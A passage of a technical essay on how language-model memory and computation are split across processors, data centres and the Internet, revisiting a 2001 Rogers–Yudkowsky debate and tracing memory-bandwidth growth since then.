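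In the mixture-of-experts models, the busiest processor had to read 1.4 to 4 times as many bytes of expert parameters as the average one. A token uses at most 8 of a layer's 128 to 384 experts, so the processors do unequal amounts of work for each token. With 64 users, the busiest processor read only 1.1 times as much as the average. Arif and colleagues suspected that this kind of imbalance delayed DeepSeek-R1.

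An operator can also store extra copies of the most heavily used experts. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) that, when writing answers, it divided the 256 experts in each layer, plus 32 duplicates, among 144 processors. The duplicates spread the work more evenly across the processors but take up extra memory.

### Keeping copies the same

Copies of a model's parameters cause little trouble when the model is in use, because the parameters do not change. The KV cache changes, but each processor adds only to its own part.

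In training, each copy of the model processes different text and calculates different corrections to the parameters. The copies must average these corrections before continuing, or they will become different models. Suppose each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model occupies 16 H100s, and each processor has a network link of 50 GB per second. To average two-byte corrections among many copies, each processor must send about 17.5 GB, which takes a third of a second. If each copy processes 64,000 tokens between updates, at 40% of peak speed, the arithmetic takes about four seconds. Averaging therefore adds modestly to the training time, and the system can hide some of the delay by sending the corrections for one layer while it calculates those for another.

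In ordinary programs, two processors may each keep a copy of the same data and change it at unpredictable times, so the system has to check for conflicting changes before a processor relies on its copy. Neural networks avoid most of this work because programmers know in advance which processor will write which numbers, and when.

### Failures

A job that needs every machine stops when any one of them fails. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 processors, or one about every three hours. That is about one interruption per processor every six years. At that rate, a machine with 8 processors would run for more than eight months between interruptions, and a rack with 72 for about a month. Failures are therefore a constant problem for a company training a model on thousands of machines, but a minor one for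 an operator running a finished model on one rack.

Training systems regularly save the model's state to limit the work lost in a failure. If a system saves every half hour and takes ten minutes to restart, an average failure loses 25 minutes, or about 14% of three hours. Saving more often reduces this loss, but each save also takes time. Meta's training was productive more than 90% of the time. Borui Wan and colleagues reported 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 processors in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025).

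### Efficiency on thousands of processors

All these overheads reduce the share of peak processing power that a training system uses. Meta's system used 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384, so doubling the number of processors made training about 1.9 times as fast.

Two 2025 reports from Huawei give figures for its Ascend processors. *Pangu Ultra*, by Yichun Yin and colleagues, reported more than 50% of peak for an ordinary model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 processors. *Pangu Ultra MoE*, by Yehui Tang and colleagues, reported 30% for a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000. The lower figure is consistent with the extra communication and uneven work that experts cause, though the two models also differ in other ways. Even a single processor runs well below its peak, so splitting the model accounts for only part of the loss in any of these systems.

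The best way to divide a model in use depends on the model and the number of users. In a 2025 test on 12 machines with 8 H100s each, the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, divided a DeepSeek model mainly by expert. Each machine generated about 22,000 tokens per second across many users, up to five times as many as with ordinary division within layers on the same hardware.

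These results contradict premise 4 for distances within a data centre. No processor in Meta's system could have held more than a small fraction of the model, yet the system used its processors about as well with 16,384 of them as with 8,192. The results are consistent with Rogers, who accepted in 2001 that an AI could grow over machines in the same room. But this approach depends on putting a processor next to every part of the memory, so an operator who needs more memory also has to buy more processing power.

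### A shared pool of memory

Li and colleagues propose buying memory separately from processors. In their FengHuang design, each processor keeps a small, fast local memory, and a special chip connects all the processors to a large shared pool. While a processor works on one operation, it fetches the data for the next one from the pool. They argue that this should work better for neural networks than for ordinary programs because a network's operations follow a known order.

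One study simulated four processors with a shared memory pool of 1,152 GB and compared them with a machine of eight H200s that had the same total memory. Each processor needed 10 to 20 GB of local memory, compared with 144 GB on each H200, a reduction of up to 93%. With three large models, the four processors started answering 8 to 33% sooner than the eight H200s. Once each processor could read the pool at 4.8 TB per second, they also finished answering ordinary questions about as quickly as the H200s. At 4.0 TB per second, Grok-1 generated text slightly more slowly than on the H200s.

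The claim that FengHuang can halve the number of processors, from eight to four, depends on assumptions about faster hardware. Li and colleagues simulated the system, which nobody has yet built. They assumed that each of the four processors had a third more processing power than an H200 and local memory 1.5 to 2 times as fast. In the faster version, the four had as much total local bandwidth as the eight they replaced. The shared pool of memory also had to be about as fast as an H200's local memory. The simulation therefore suggests that distant memory can replace local memory if it has similar bandwidth and the system can predict which data the processor will need early enough to fetch it in time.

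Li and colleagues also calculate that processors could exchange data through the pool 16 to 70 times as fast as over Nvidia's links. The figure of 70 is for small messages, and assumes that the pool replaces 14 transfers with one and that each transfer is 5 times as fast. But a write, a completion signal and a read take 0.35 microseconds together in their design, which is about 15 times as fast as the 5.11 microseconds that *SiFAR* measured on eight H200s. This smaller gain would still cut Llama's 160 exchanges from 0.8 milliseconds to less than 0.06.

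### Memory close to the processor

Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Memory*, argue for the opposite approach. They consider huge shared memories untenable for two reasons. First, manufacturers can no longer make memory much cheaper by shrinking it, so a huge pool will be very expensive. Second, moving a bit over a longer distance takes more energy, and longer connections carry less data. The table gives their figures for four ways of connecting memory to a processor. The last column applies these figures to reading Llama's 140 GB once.

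| Connection | Energy per bit, in trillionths of a joule | Bandwidth per chip | Energy to read Llama 3 70B once |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same chip | 0.005 | 131 TB per second | 0.006 joules |
| Chips bonded face to face | 0.6 | 2.5 TB per second | 0.7 joules |
| High-bandwidth memory beside the processor | 2 | 1.2 TB per second | 2.2 joules |
| Ordinary memory on a circuit board | 10 | 0.1 TB per second | 11 joules |

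Dayo and colleagues propose stacking a private memory directly on each processor for the data that only it uses. High-bandwidth memory in the same package would hold data that several processors share, and ordinary memory outside the package would hold large or rarely used data. Programs would explicitly specify where data is stored. Some processing power might go unused, but the system would make better use of its memory.

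Their argument about cost applies to all memory, not just pools, and a pool can reduce the total if the processors would otherwise each keep capacity they seldom use. Their argument about energy is stronger, though calling remote memory "prohibitively expensive" goes too far for language models. A transceiver that Li and colleagues cite uses 3 trillionths of a joule per bit, so sending all of Llama's parameters over one such link would use about 3.4 joules. An H100 running at its full 700 watts uses about 29 joules in the 42 milliseconds it takes to read the same amount of data. Each link would therefore add a little over a tenth to the energy used per token.

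The two proposals also differ less than they first appear. *The Future of Memory* is a short position paper without experiments. It is mainly about ordinary servers, whose programs are much harder to predict than a neural network. Its design still needs a large memory outside the package, because terabytes do not fit inside one. FengHuang works only because each processor has a small, very fast memory of its own.

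It remains uncertain whether a processor can fetch data early enough when running a mixture of experts. Oliveira and colleagues simulated an earlier design that fetched parameters one layer ahead from high-bandwidth flash, a fast relative of the solid-state drive. With mixtures of experts, 86 to 96% of the data it fetched was wasted, because the fetches came too late or the data did not fit in a buffer of a few megabytes. FengHuang's 10 to 20 GB of local memory should avoid much of this waste, but its simulation also assumed that fetching follows a predictable order.

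Oliveira and colleagues prefer to put the flash in the processor's own package and have the hardware time the fetches according to what the processor is reading. In their simulations, producing answers at 20 tokens per second this way took less than a third as many processors as dividing the models among ordinary ones. They also calculated that, without any limit on capacity, one processor could run each of the five mixtures of experts at that speed for a single user, instead of the four to eight now needed just to hold the parameters. The 405-billion-parameter Llama gained much less. Serving 64 users took 128 processors with or without the capacity limit, because the system needed their combined bandwidth.

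## Splitting memory across the Internet

Eight processors in one machine can combine their results in about 5 microseconds. A message between two homes on the Internet often takes tens of milliseconds, thousands of times as long. On 27 and 28 May 2001, Rogers and Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list about whether an AI could run over the Internet. Rogers accepted that one could grow across machines in the same room.

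### The exchange of May 2001

Rogers first claimed that most problems lose performance when programmers spread them over slow links. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should start an AI on the Internet, but he was thinking of a "seed AI", one that can rewrite its own program. He argued that if people can write programs for distributed machines, a mature seed AI that had started on a closely connected cluster could adapt itself to the Internet.

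Rogers replied that there is no point in adapting if the result is less capable. He argued that a distributed system's performance peaks as it grows and then falls, and that the peak comes with fewer machines when networks are slow or problems are complex. This claim is stronger than Amdahl's law, which says that extra processors help less and less but never slow a program down. It holds for many programs because each new machine also adds messages. Suppose a job takes 1,000 seconds on one machine and each machine adds one second of coordination. With P machines, the job takes 1,000/P + P seconds. It finishes fastest with about 32 machines, in 63 seconds, while 1,000 machines are no faster than one. Rogers added that a seed AI could do this calculation itself and would see no reason to spread.

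Yudkowsky answered that the AI would not have to run the same program. It could split off independent pieces of work and collect the results a second, a minute or an hour later. Its largest fast thought would be no larger than before, but it could have large, very slow thoughts or a huge number of small, fast ones. He conceded that S, the communication delay divided by the time for one step, would be enormous compared with the brain's value of 1. A high S means that messages between the parts take many steps to arrive, but how much this reduces the AI's thinking depends on how often the parts need each other's results.

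The next day Rogers argued that many algorithms cannot be changed to suit a loosely distributed system. Companies would have paid well to run certain programs faster, he said, yet nobody had moved those programs onto such systems, and he did not think this was an accident. He expected a well-designed basement cluster to beat an AI on the Internet "by any useful metric".

Yudkowsky thought Rogers was treating an AI as a single algorithm, when it would be a system of many components. The AI could rewrite some components to tolerate delay and keep the others in one place. On this view, a thought is hard to split only if it uses a wide range of data and nobody can predict which operation will immediately need another's result. John Marlow, another member of the list, asked why people could not link several basement clusters.

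By this point both men accepted that some thoughts must stay local, but they disagreed about how much of intelligence consists of them. In 2001 Hal Finney wrote that only a small fraction of problems seemed to suit the Internet, but that nobody knew whether someone could design a mind that did. Yudkowsky conceded to him that if network delays were too long for the AI of the day, its builders would have to wait until they could buy a large enough supercomputer. He thought this unlikely because he expected software to be the main constraint. Engineers can now give a more definite answer for language models, because they know exactly which parts of the calculation depend on which results.

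### One token over a 50-millisecond link

Suppose ten home computers run Llama 3 70B together. Each has a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, enough for eight of the model's 80 layers, which take up 14 GB. A message takes 50 milliseconds to travel from one computer to another. The table gives only the communication time. The last row is for a single processor that fetches all the parameters from the other machines at 100 megabits per second.

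| Method | Time per token | An answer of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the model by layer (10 hand-offs) | 0.5 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Divide every layer (160 synchronizations) | 8 seconds | 67 minutes |
| Fetch the parameters | 3 hours | 65 days |

Distant memory is therefore nearly useless to a processor that has to fetch the parameters, but quite useful if each machine calculates with the parameters it holds. Reading the parameters from a local solid-state drive takes 20 seconds per token, so even the 8-second method is faster, though it uses ten processors instead of one.

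If each card reads its 14 GB in 28 milliseconds, then S is about 1.8 for each hand-off. S is about 100 million if measured against the card's clock cycle instead. Yudkowsky was right that the larger number is a poor measure of how much work is lost.

Rogers was right about the peak, at least for a single user. When the model is divided by layer, each additional machine adds 50 milliseconds per token without speeding anything up, so the best number of machines is the smallest that can hold the model. As in a data centre, serving more users at once raises total output but not the speed for each user.

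His basement cluster would also have been faster than computers connected over the Internet on the hardware of 2001. Holding the 140 GB of parameters in main memory would have taken about 560 ordinary computers with 250 MB each. A telephone modem needed about four seconds to send the 16 KB that pass between layers, so 560 transfers would have taken at least 36 minutes per token. Sixteen computers in a basement could have kept the parameters on their hard disks instead. If each had read a sixteenth of every layer at 30 MB per second, a token would have taken about five minutes.

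### Running a model on volunteers' computers

*Petals* (2022) describes a working system of this kind. The user's computer finds a chain of servers that together hold all the layers of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Each server keeps the KV cache for its own layers, so the cache is distributed too. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of its speed and compares it with offloading to a computer's main memory.

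| Model and hardware | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, three servers, round trip under 5 milliseconds | 2.29 |
| Llama 2 70B, three servers, round trip of 100 milliseconds | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 70B, one processor with offloading | 0.14 |
| BLOOM, three processors in one server | 2.46 |
| BLOOM, 14 servers in Europe and North America | 0.83 |
| BLOOM, offloading at its theoretical best | 0.18 |

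In the Llama results, cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits per second made no difference for short texts because the messages are so small. The longer round trip added 0.2 seconds per token, which matches the delay expected from four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds: one from the user to the first server, two between servers and one back to the user.

Counting trips predicts the slowdown less accurately when many people share the servers. With ten servers and ten users, the same increase in delay reduced each user's speed from 1.05 tokens per second to 0.34. Each token took two seconds longer, but eleven trips should have added only about half a second.

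BLOOM ran a third as fast when split across two continents as it did in a single server. Some of that loss came from slower processors, so distance slowed it by less than a factor of three, far less than the "orders of magnitude" that Rogers expected. The distributed system was more than four times as fast as the best possible offloading. When processing many input texts at once, it was only slightly faster (179 tokens per second against 170), because a processor that offloads can use each parameter it fetches for the whole batch.

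Volunteers' machines can disconnect at any moment, and when one does, its KV cache is lost. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each server, so a replacement can recompute the missing keys and values. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a smaller version of BLOOM with texts of 1,024 tokens. When one transfer in a thousand failed, their method generated 7.8 tokens per second, compared with 0.5 for a system that restarted after every failure. With no failures, the extra bookkeeping and less mature software reduced the speed from 15.5 tokens per second to 10.7.

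### Whole copies at every site

Training over the Internet is harder because the copies of the model at different sites normally have to average their corrections after every step. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and was trained in 235,000 updates. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each update would take eight days and the whole training about 5,000 years, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

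In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind greatly reduced the communication between sites with *DiLoCo*. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, then shares the total change. The copies drift apart, so the method is not equivalent to ordinary training, but they found only a small loss of quality. DiLoCo is close to what Marlow suggested in 2001, since each site can be a tightly connected cluster and the slow links between sites carry data only occasionally.

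The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5, so eight sites do the useful work of about five. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one data centre for the same result, and would do the useful work of about 1,700. Adding sites would then bring diminishing returns but not the peak that Rogers predicted, though nobody has tested the trend anywhere near 10,000 sites.

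The largest model in this family is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In their March 2026 paper of the same name, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues described its training as the largest collaborative run over the Internet so far, in both parameters and computation. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, with an average of 17 at a time. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors.

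DiLoCo requires every site to hold the full training state, so it does not spread memory across sites. For a 72-billion-parameter model, that state takes about 1.15 TB at 16 bytes per parameter. Eight B200s have roughly 1.5 TB of memory. Each site also has to store changes it has not yet sent, and the software moves this store out of the processors' memory when it is not in use. The run's twenty sites had twenty times the processing power of one site, but they could not train a larger model than one site could.

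The participants trained for 20 minutes, then exchanged results for an average of 70 seconds, so their processors were calculating 94.5% of the time. To keep the exchange short, each participant sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 numbers. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block. Sending every number at 32 bits would take 146 times as much data.

Even so, one site's changes come to about 2 GB. A participant downloading from 19 others would receive 37 GB, which would take ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second. The reported 70 seconds is plausible if the limit applied to each of a site's eight processors. If it applied to the whole site, the processors would have spent only about two-thirds of the time calculating.

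Lidin and colleagues compare the result with two earlier models trained over the Internet and two trained in data centres. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of an everyday description.

| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 |
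| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B is about as good as the two data-centre models, which is strong evidence that slow links need not ruin a large model. The models were trained on different data, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the scores don't show exactly how much the slow links reduced performance. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a thirteenth of the number Meta used for Llama 3 70B.

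### Training a model that no participant holds

Dividing the model by layer would also spread the memory needed for training, but the messages between machines are much larger than when the model writes, because training sends thousands of tokens through the layers at once. For a text of 4,096 tokens, with 5,120 numbers per token and 32 bits per number, each message is 671 megabits. Sending it takes more than three seconds on a home connection of 200 megabits per second, while the calculation between messages may take a third of a second.

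Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, found a way to shrink these messages by up to 99%. They report training models with billions of parameters over links as slow as 80 megabits per second, with the same progress per step as in a data centre with 100-gigabit links. In 2026, their company, Pluralis Research, used a version of the method to train Pluralis-8B over the public Internet. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe this training run in *Agora*.

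The method requires everything a layer adds to a token's list of 5,120 numbers to be a mixture of the same 51 or so fixed patterns. The sending machine transmits only how much of each pattern the list contains. The receiving machine already has the patterns and the token's fixed starting values, so it can rebuild the list exactly. The same compression works for the errors that travel back through the layers. *ResBM* (2026) takes a related approach, which it says engineers are building into IOTA, another distributed training network.

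Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion parameters in 32 layers, divided into seven stages. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 contributed machines trained it, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and no contributor held more than one stage. Many machines worked on the same stage, each with its own copy, and every 20 steps they averaged 5% of their parameters while training continued. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Around step 40,000, many left at once, which disturbed the loss, but it recovered within a few thousand steps.

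The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of processing power, that is 63% of what a cluster of H100s achieves with a similar model. On the contributed machines, a typical batch spent 276 milliseconds in calculation and 139 milliseconds waiting. The delay slowed training so little because the training text is known in advance. Hundreds of programs fed batches into the stages, so a machine usually had other work to do while one batch was in transit. When a model is writing for one user, its machines have no other work to do during the delay.

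Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model in a data centre, which reached a slightly lower loss. The reference used the same compressed design and ran for only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison therefore measures the effect of distance and unreliable machines, but not the effect of restricting every layer to 51 patterns. Pluralis also provided a stable core of 44 machines, including all those for the first and last stages, so the run did not rely on volunteers alone.

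The run was a modest demonstration of distributed memory, because training Pluralis-8B takes about 138 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, which fits on a single B200. The contributors' graphics cards had about 3 TB of memory in total at any one time, but most of it held copies of the same stages or temporary results. Still, the run showed that people whose cards have 24 GB each can train a model that none of them could train alone.

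It also gave a clear example of Rogers's peak. The last stage was the slowest and held up all the others, but Pluralis decided against adding machines to it. More copies would have drifted further apart and slowed learning, and Avraham and colleagues judged that this would outweigh the gain in speed.

Larger models need less bandwidth for each operation. Doubling the length of each token's list doubles the size of the hand-offs but quadruples the calculation in each layer, so a fixed delay also takes up a smaller share of the time. Rogers's belief that complex problems make the peak come earlier therefore does not hold for these networks. A larger model benefits less if its layers no longer fit on the participants' cards, because it then needs more stages and hand-offs.

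### How far Internet training can grow

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training over the Internet is probably feasible even for the largest models, and that the difficulty is assembling enough processors. The largest training runs over the Internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network had about 1/300 of the throughput of a leading data centre.

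The computation used for training over the Internet had been growing about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models. At those rates, Internet training would catch up with the largest models in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that the growth can last that long. It uses two older projects as a guide to how large a network might become. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate the movements of proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. In 100 days it could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a leading model of 2023 or early 2024. The Bitcoin network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and a data centre of that price could do 3 × 10^27 operations.

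These comparisons suggest that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but Epoch expects them to remain behind the largest models this decade. The two runs of 2026 did not continue the rapid growth. Covenant-72B used an amount of computation within the range Epoch gave for earlier runs, and Pluralis-8B used only 3 × 10^22 operations.

The forecast is mainly about processing power. In the DiLoCo family, each site's memory still limits the size of the model. Splitting the model across sites by layer removes that limit, but the largest such run described here had 8.6 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B.

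Large companies have less reason to use the public Internet, because they can build their own connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI expects companies to build data centres of several gigawatts before they try this.

### Groups of models that exchange text

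A system can also combine complete models that send each other ordinary text, which is close to Yudkowsky's many small fast thoughts. Each model runs on its own machine and keeps its own parameters and KV cache. A 70-billion-parameter model on H100s takes about 21 seconds to write a 500-token message. The message is only about 2 KB, so sending it over a link with a 50-millisecond delay adds a negligible amount to that time.

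Each new member adds to the group's total memory, but the benefit depends on what the members store. Ten copies of Llama 3 70B take up 1.4 TB and store no more facts than one copy, though they can hold ten different texts in their KV caches. Ten models trained on different subjects could store more facts between them. One member can use a fact stored in another only if it sends the right question or the other happens to include that fact in a message.

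Some questions also require machines to exchange a lot of data. Suppose one machine has a list of claims that its papers support, another has a list of claims that its papers refute, and they must determine whether any claim is on both lists. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved that, in the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows in proportion to the number of possible claims, even if a small chance of error is acceptable. With a billion possible claims, one machine can send its complete list as a billion bits, which takes ten seconds at 100 megabits per second. A language model writing 24 tokens per second conveys at most about 17 bits per token, so it would need four weeks. Communicating in text therefore slows this task far more than the Internet connection does, though the machines can still complete it.

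In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared groups of models with single models across 180 combinations of model, task and organisation, giving both the same tools and total token budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a group with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single model. On research using web pages, a group of equals scored about 9% higher. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of group scored 39 to 70% lower than a single model.

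Groups also tended to help little, or do harm, once a single model could solve about 45% of a task. Members that did not check one another's results multiplied errors about 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold under a coordinator. The token budget was fixed, so every message between members left fewer tokens for the task. A group with a separate budget for each member might do better, but the planning results fit Yudkowsky's concession that some thoughts do not divide well.

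## How memory and computing power have grown since 2001

Rogers believed in 2001 that memory was falling further behind processors every year. If he was right and the trend has continued, memory should now be scarcer than processing power in almost every computer. His estimate and a later one by John Sokol are precise enough to check.

### Rogers's estimate of 2001

In April 2001, Rogers wrote that memory bandwidth had been growing at about 10% of the rate of processor speed since at least the late 1980s. He also expected faster processors to help less and less, which assumes that the gap would keep growing.

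Engineers had worried about this for a decade. In 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem the "memory wall". *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeats their reasoning. Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in the cache and fetches the other 20% from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five cycles, fetching takes more than one cycle per operation on average. A processor that could do an operation every cycle would then spend part of its time waiting for data, and making it faster would not help.

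Gholami and colleagues measured how the best server hardware had grown over about 20 years, starting in 1998.

| | Growth every two years | Growth per year | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak processing power | 3.0 times | 73% | 60,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 26% | 100 times |
| Bandwidth between processors | 1.4 times | 18% | 30 times |

Bandwidth grew a hundredfold in 20 years. If it had grown at a tenth of the rate of processing power, it would have grown by 7% a year, or about fourfold over the same period. Rogers was right that processing power would grow faster than bandwidth, but he greatly underestimated how fast bandwidth would grow.

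*Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) still gives 7% as the annual growth of memory "performance". Textbooks traditionally use that figure for latency, so applying it to bandwidth understates bandwidth growth.

Rogers also wrote that latency had become much worse, and that description still holds. The time a memory access takes has changed little, but a processor now does far more in that time. An access that takes 100 billionths of a second lasts about 3 cycles on a 25-megahertz processor from 1990, about 100 on a 1-gigahertz processor from 2001, and about 500 on a 5-gigahertz processor today.

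### Sokol's estimate of 2004

Sokol recalls calculating in 2004 that computers would match the brain's memory throughput in about 25 years, around 2029. He used his lower figure for the brain, 1 TB per second, and started from a PC that moved 833 MB per second. He says bandwidth was improving by 11% a year.

These numbers are inconsistent. An increase in bandwidth from 833 MB to 1 TB per second is 1,200-fold, which would take 68 years at 11% a year. Reaching it in 25 years would take 33% a year. His starting point also seems too low, because an 833-megahertz bus in a PC of that time moved eight bytes at once, or about 6.7 GB per second.

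A single processor reached 1 TB per second in late 2018, about ten years before Sokol's date, when AMD launched the Radeon Instinct MI60. The MI60 was a graphics processor adapted for data centres, and the best graphics cards could already read about 35 GB per second in 2004. Reaching 1 TB from there took growth of 27% a year, almost the rate that Gholami and colleagues measured. The main memory of an ordinary desktop PC went from 6.4 GB per second in 2004 to about 100 in 2026, or 13% a year. Sokol's growth rate was therefore nearly right for PCs, but his date was too late because AI moved to processors with much faster memory. He now lists their thousands of parallel memory channels among the things he failed to foresee.

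His upper figure for the brain was 10,000 TB per second, which he expected computers to reach around 2100. No single processor is close to that. But according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 processors reads 576 TB per second, so 18 racks read more than 10,000 TB per second. Whether this counts as reaching his figure depends on premise 4, because each processor reads only its own part of the memory.

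### Growth on a single chip

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 processors that researchers used for AI between 2010 and 2023. Processing power doubled every 2.3 years (35% a year), memory capacity every 4 years (19% a year) and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years (18% a year). The doubling times for memory capacity and bandwidth are uncertain by a year or more in each direction, but even the fastest estimates are slower than the growth in processing power.

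Epoch AI's 35% is half the rate that Gholami and colleagues found, probably because Epoch AI compares processors on 32-bit numbers throughout. Much of the progress came from using shorter numbers and from circuits built to multiply large tables of them. Epoch AI estimates that switching to 16 bits on such circuits made processors about ten times as fast. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites a January 2026 study by Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson of Nvidia's data-centre processors only. It found that the processors' 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, which is growth of 62% a year.

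The next table shows how the balance between memory and computing power changed in five of these processors. The last column gives the minimum arithmetic intensity a program needs, by the roofline rule, to use the whole processor. A higher number means memory is further behind computing power.

| Processor | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Bandwidth | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
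| V100 (2017) | 125 | 16 GB | 0.9 TB per second | 139 |
| A100, larger version (2020) | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB per second | 153 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB per second | 295 |
| H200 (2024) | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second | 206 |
| B200 (2025) | 2,250 | 186 GB | 8 TB per second | 281 |

Memory has kept pace with processing power on Nvidia's main chips since 2022, at least for 16-bit arithmetic. From the H100 to the B200, processing power, memory bandwidth and memory capacity all grew by a factor of about 2.3. Patel and Singh compare the B200 with the older A100 and find about seven times the processing power but only four times the bandwidth. They treat this gap as part of a continuing trend, but all of the widening happened between the A100 and the H100.

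Newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers speed up arithmetic and reading together, so they hardly change the balance between processing speed and memory bandwidth, though the gap looks far larger when operations are counted per byte. A GB200 does about 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 1,250 for each byte it reads. Each byte holds two of those numbers, so the chip does about 625 operations per number read, compared with 590 for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's next version, the GB300, has about 50% more memory. It also widens the gap, because it has 50% more processing power at 4 bits but the same bandwidth.

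### Growth of all chips together

Companies also buy many more chips every year. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million TB per second (range 68 to 75 million), about 300,000 times the data rate of all Internet traffic. The total has grown 4.1-fold a year (range 4.0 to 4.5). Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips shipped by the bandwidth of each, and the largest uncertainty is how Nvidia's sales were split between H100s and H200s.

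Epoch AI estimates that total processing power grew more slowly than bandwidth, by a factor of 3.4 a year. So across all AI chips, the bandwidth available for each operation increases slightly every year, reversing the trend that worried Rogers and Sokol.

Most of this growth came from making more chips. Bandwidth per chip grows by 20 to 40% a year, while the world's total bandwidth quadruples. Making more chips helps with the largest models only because a data centre can combine the memory of many chips.

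A later estimate suggests the balance is still moving towards memory. Jason Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how much work the chips sold so far could do for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. This capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak processing power for 8-bit numbers grew 2.6-fold. The Russian technology site iXBT gives further details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The calculation assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens already in the KV cache and adds about 1,000 more, so the result depends heavily on memory.

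By this measure, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s. Memory accounts for only part of this difference, since the GB300 has twice the capacity of an H200 and 1.7 times the bandwidth. The rest must come mainly from 4-bit arithmetic and faster links between processors. The estimate is theoretical, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, GB300s processed about half as many tokens as predicted. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because the next generation should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

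### When a faster-growing resource stops being scarce

In the long run, the resource that grows more slowly limits the total, and Epoch AI concludes that this will be processing power. Its calculation for a rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6 shows why. Each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000. For B users, one round of prompts and answers needs

1.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of reading from memory.

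The 869 milliseconds are for reading the parameters, which all users share. The rack can do the arithmetic and the reading at the same time by processing the next users' prompts while it writes answers for the current ones, so a round takes as long as the slower job. With 400 users, the arithmetic takes 600 milliseconds and the reading 1,069, so only faster memory would shorten the round. With 2,000 users, the arithmetic takes 3,000 milliseconds and the reading 1,869, so only a faster processor would shorten it. With 869 users, both take 1.3 seconds, so the round gets shorter only if both the memory and the processor are faster.

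Real racks fall short of these speeds. Epoch AI fitted the calculation to 111 test runs and found that the racks achieved about 65% of peak processing power but only 30% of peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also accounts for delays between processors. These percentages raise the balance point from 869 users to about 4,500. Memory is therefore the limit over a wider range of user numbers than the specifications suggest, and bandwidth would have to grow faster than processing power for some years before that changed.

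Whether memory or processing power is the limit also depends on the kind of request. Epoch AI assumes that the rack processes every prompt from the beginning. Longer prompts then add arithmetic faster than they add memory reads, so processing power becomes the limit with fewer users (130 for prompts of 25,000 tokens). If the long text is already in the KV cache, as in the estimate for AI agents, the rack skips most of that arithmetic but still reads the cache for every new token, so memory is more likely to be the limit.

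### Growth of training

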